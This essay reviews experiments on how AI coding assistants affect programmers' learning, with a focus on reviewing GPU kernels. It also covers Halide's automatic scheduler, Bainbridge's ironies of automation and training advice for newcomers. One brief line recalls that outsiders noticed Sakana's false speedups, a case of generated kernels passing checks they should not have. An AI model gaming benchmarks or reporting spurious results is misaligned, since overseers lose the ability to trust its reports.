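Nobody seems to have tested whether people learn to check kernels by writing them, but there are several experiments on other kinds of programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several activities at once. They had 35 minutes to write two small programs, and half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant capable of writing the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

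According to Anthropic, which backed the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the AI group did worse at every experience level. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

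The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how developers now lose this practice when they paste an error into an agent and get a fix in seconds, often without understanding why it works.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap among 55 undergraduates who wrote three short programs in C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the programs, and students who could only search the web scored 69%. When asked about the tasks afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Neither group had forgotten much, so the difference came from what they took in at the start. However, some of the questions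 were about details of the students' own solutions, which a good programmer might also forget.

The experiment most similar to reviewing kernels written by an agent is in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026). In it, 54 computer science students built a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write the code themselves. The agent group met more of the requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code.

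Reviewing the agent's changes carefully didn't close the gap. Students who accepted the changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The careful reviewers had also known more beforehand, yet they still scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. These subgroups had only seven and six people, but the result should concern companies that expect engineers to learn kernels by approving patches. The problem also didn't show in the finished work, because beginners with the agent produced code as accurate as the experts'.

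The largest experiment suggests the opposite. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Access to ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, including 26 to 31 points on two tasks chosen to be beyond the apprentices' training. When the apprentices who had been given ChatGPT then answered questions about each task without AI, they did no worse than the comparison group, and they did better on several tasks.

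This may be because the comparison group had no internet access and was less likely to attempt the hardest tasks, and people learn little from a task they can't start. A programmer who would never have tried to write a kernel alone may therefore learn something by working on one with an agent, even if an engineer who could have managed without the agent learns less.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

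Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
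| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the twelve in the first three averaged about 33%. The people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

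Experiments that assign people to different kinds of help avoid this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably harm exam scores.

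*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an unrestricted model with two tutors that could not give complete solutions, using 54 people who were learning algorithms. Among lower-aptitude learners, test scores rose by 28.4 and 26.0 percentage points with the tutors and by 21.8 with the unrestricted model. No group had more than 11 people, so these results only weakly support holding back answers.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which about ten minutes of AI help with problems such as arithmetic made people perform worse and give up more often once they no longer had it. Fan notes that the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Persistence matters in kernel work because good designs often start out slow.

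Fan warns that none of these studies shows how AI affects skills across a whole population. The experiments are small or tied to one setting, and the large records of how people use AI don't show what they can do without it. The evidence is even weaker for performance engineers, because their expertise takes years to build and the experiments last only hours or months.

### Programmers who no longer read machine code

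One reply is that programmers have given up such skills before and lost little. They wrote machine code in the early 1950s, and few programmers can read it today. maderix compares the debate about kernel agents to the earlier debate about assembly language, which replaced numeric codes with short words.

Halide, an image-processing language, is a closer precedent. A Halide programmer describes the computation separately from its schedule, which sets the order of the work and where results are stored. According to lecture slides from Stanford CS348K (2026), more than 80 programmers at Google wrote Halide in about 2017, but very few were trusted to write schedules. By 2019 an automatic scheduler produced schedules that were hard to beat by hand. Most Halide programmers lost nothing to the automatic scheduler because they had never had the skill to write schedules themselves.

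Both precedents involve tools that protect against errors better than a language model does. A poor Halide schedule makes a program slow but can't change its answers, and a compiler bug has to be fixed only once, whereas each generated kernel can contain a new bug. The reply is therefore strongest for kernels that a verifier such as Volta can prove equivalent to a trusted version. For other kernels, someone has to know what could go wrong. NVIDIA's job advert also shows that some people still read low-level code for a living. The industry may not need many of them, but it has to train their successors.

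### Models as teachers

Another reply is that the same models can teach. In *How AI is changing engineering work*, an article on IBM's website, Brodsky (2026) interviews IBM researcher Kaoutar El Maghraoui, who works on AI chips but had no training in compilers. After months of studying the subject with Claude, El Maghraoui can follow specialists' conversations and apply the ideas to real problems. Working out how PyTorch runs on different chips from documentation alone would also "have taken months".

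El Maghraoui, who already knew the neighbouring fields, says ChatGPT can be confidently wrong in ways that take domain knowledge to catch. A beginner lacks the knowledge to catch mistakes like the nonexistent function in Claude Mythos Preview's GPU tutorial.

Kernels have an advantage here over most subjects, because a learner can test many of a model's claims by running the code and timing it. An evaluator can also give immediate feedback on kernels that learners write themselves. Fan cites a 968-person trial in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided their attempts, and their skills improved greatly. Programming is a very different skill, but this kind of feedback still leaves the practice to the learner. It works less well for silent errors like the 16-bit total, since the evaluator will pass the faulty kernel if the learner doesn't know to test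 long rows.

### Automatic supervision and the cost of practice

If machines can also do the checking, people may not need the skill. Databricks already automates the validation of its generated kernels, and Rinard's agents write proofs that a computer checks. Bainbridge considered a similar use of automatic alarms to monitor industrial plants, and asked who would notice when the alarms weren't working properly. In Sakana's case, outsiders noticed the false speedups.

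Automation can greatly reduce the number of specialists needed. Once one specialist has thought of testing long rows of positive numbers, every company can run that test, and agents can suggest variations. But new chips and number formats will bring new kinds of failure, and a few people must be able to anticipate them. Those people will need to be very good, yet they will have less routine work to learn from. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

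It is unclear who would pay for that training. A junior engineer who spent a month on a kernel used to produce something the company needed. If an agent can write the same kernel for $12, the month's salary pays only for the engineer's education, and a competitor gets the benefit if the engineer leaves. Fan cites several economists who have modelled how automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire hard-to-teach skills.

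Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Companies could similarly set aside some kernels for people to write. Anthropic's old hiring test is already a free simulator for practising optimization. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can prepare people for faults nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies.

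### Advice to newcomers in 2026

Teachers of GPU programming still tell newcomers to learn the hardware. MLC's *Modern GPU Programming For MLSys*, a course text for recent chips, says that fast kernels take more than a list of tricks. It is meant to teach readers how the hardware runs a program and how a basic kernel develops into a fast one. Even Rafati and colleagues' tutorial on kernel-writing agents began with the GPU's memory levels and how to use profilers before introducing the agents.

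Newcomers are still advised to practice. Modular's *Mojo 🔥 GPU Puzzles, Edition 1*, teaches through exercises and quotes Aristotle on learning by doing. Newcomers can also study how tests fail, because GPU MODE, an open community of GPU programmers, develops its benchmarks and testing infrastructure in public. The MLSys talk on AI-written systems code credits this work and the community's feedback with making kernel evaluation more robust.

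In the *Preface* to a text on training AI models, a teacher argues that writing code is no longer the main bottleneck, and that progress depends on making large workloads run well on real machines. This fits Hume's account of how the work has shifted at Anthropic.

These teachers have an interest in saying that their subject still matters, and Modular wants people to use its language. None of them has shown that writing kernels by hand makes students better at checking kernels written by agents. The experiments do support the advice to practise, and they suggest asking a model for explanations and hints before code. Engineers may also become experts sooner than the argument about lost practice implies, since several of Anthropic's best performance engineers came straight from university.

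Newcomers may not follow advice to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite an explicit warning. One student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI could build the page for them.
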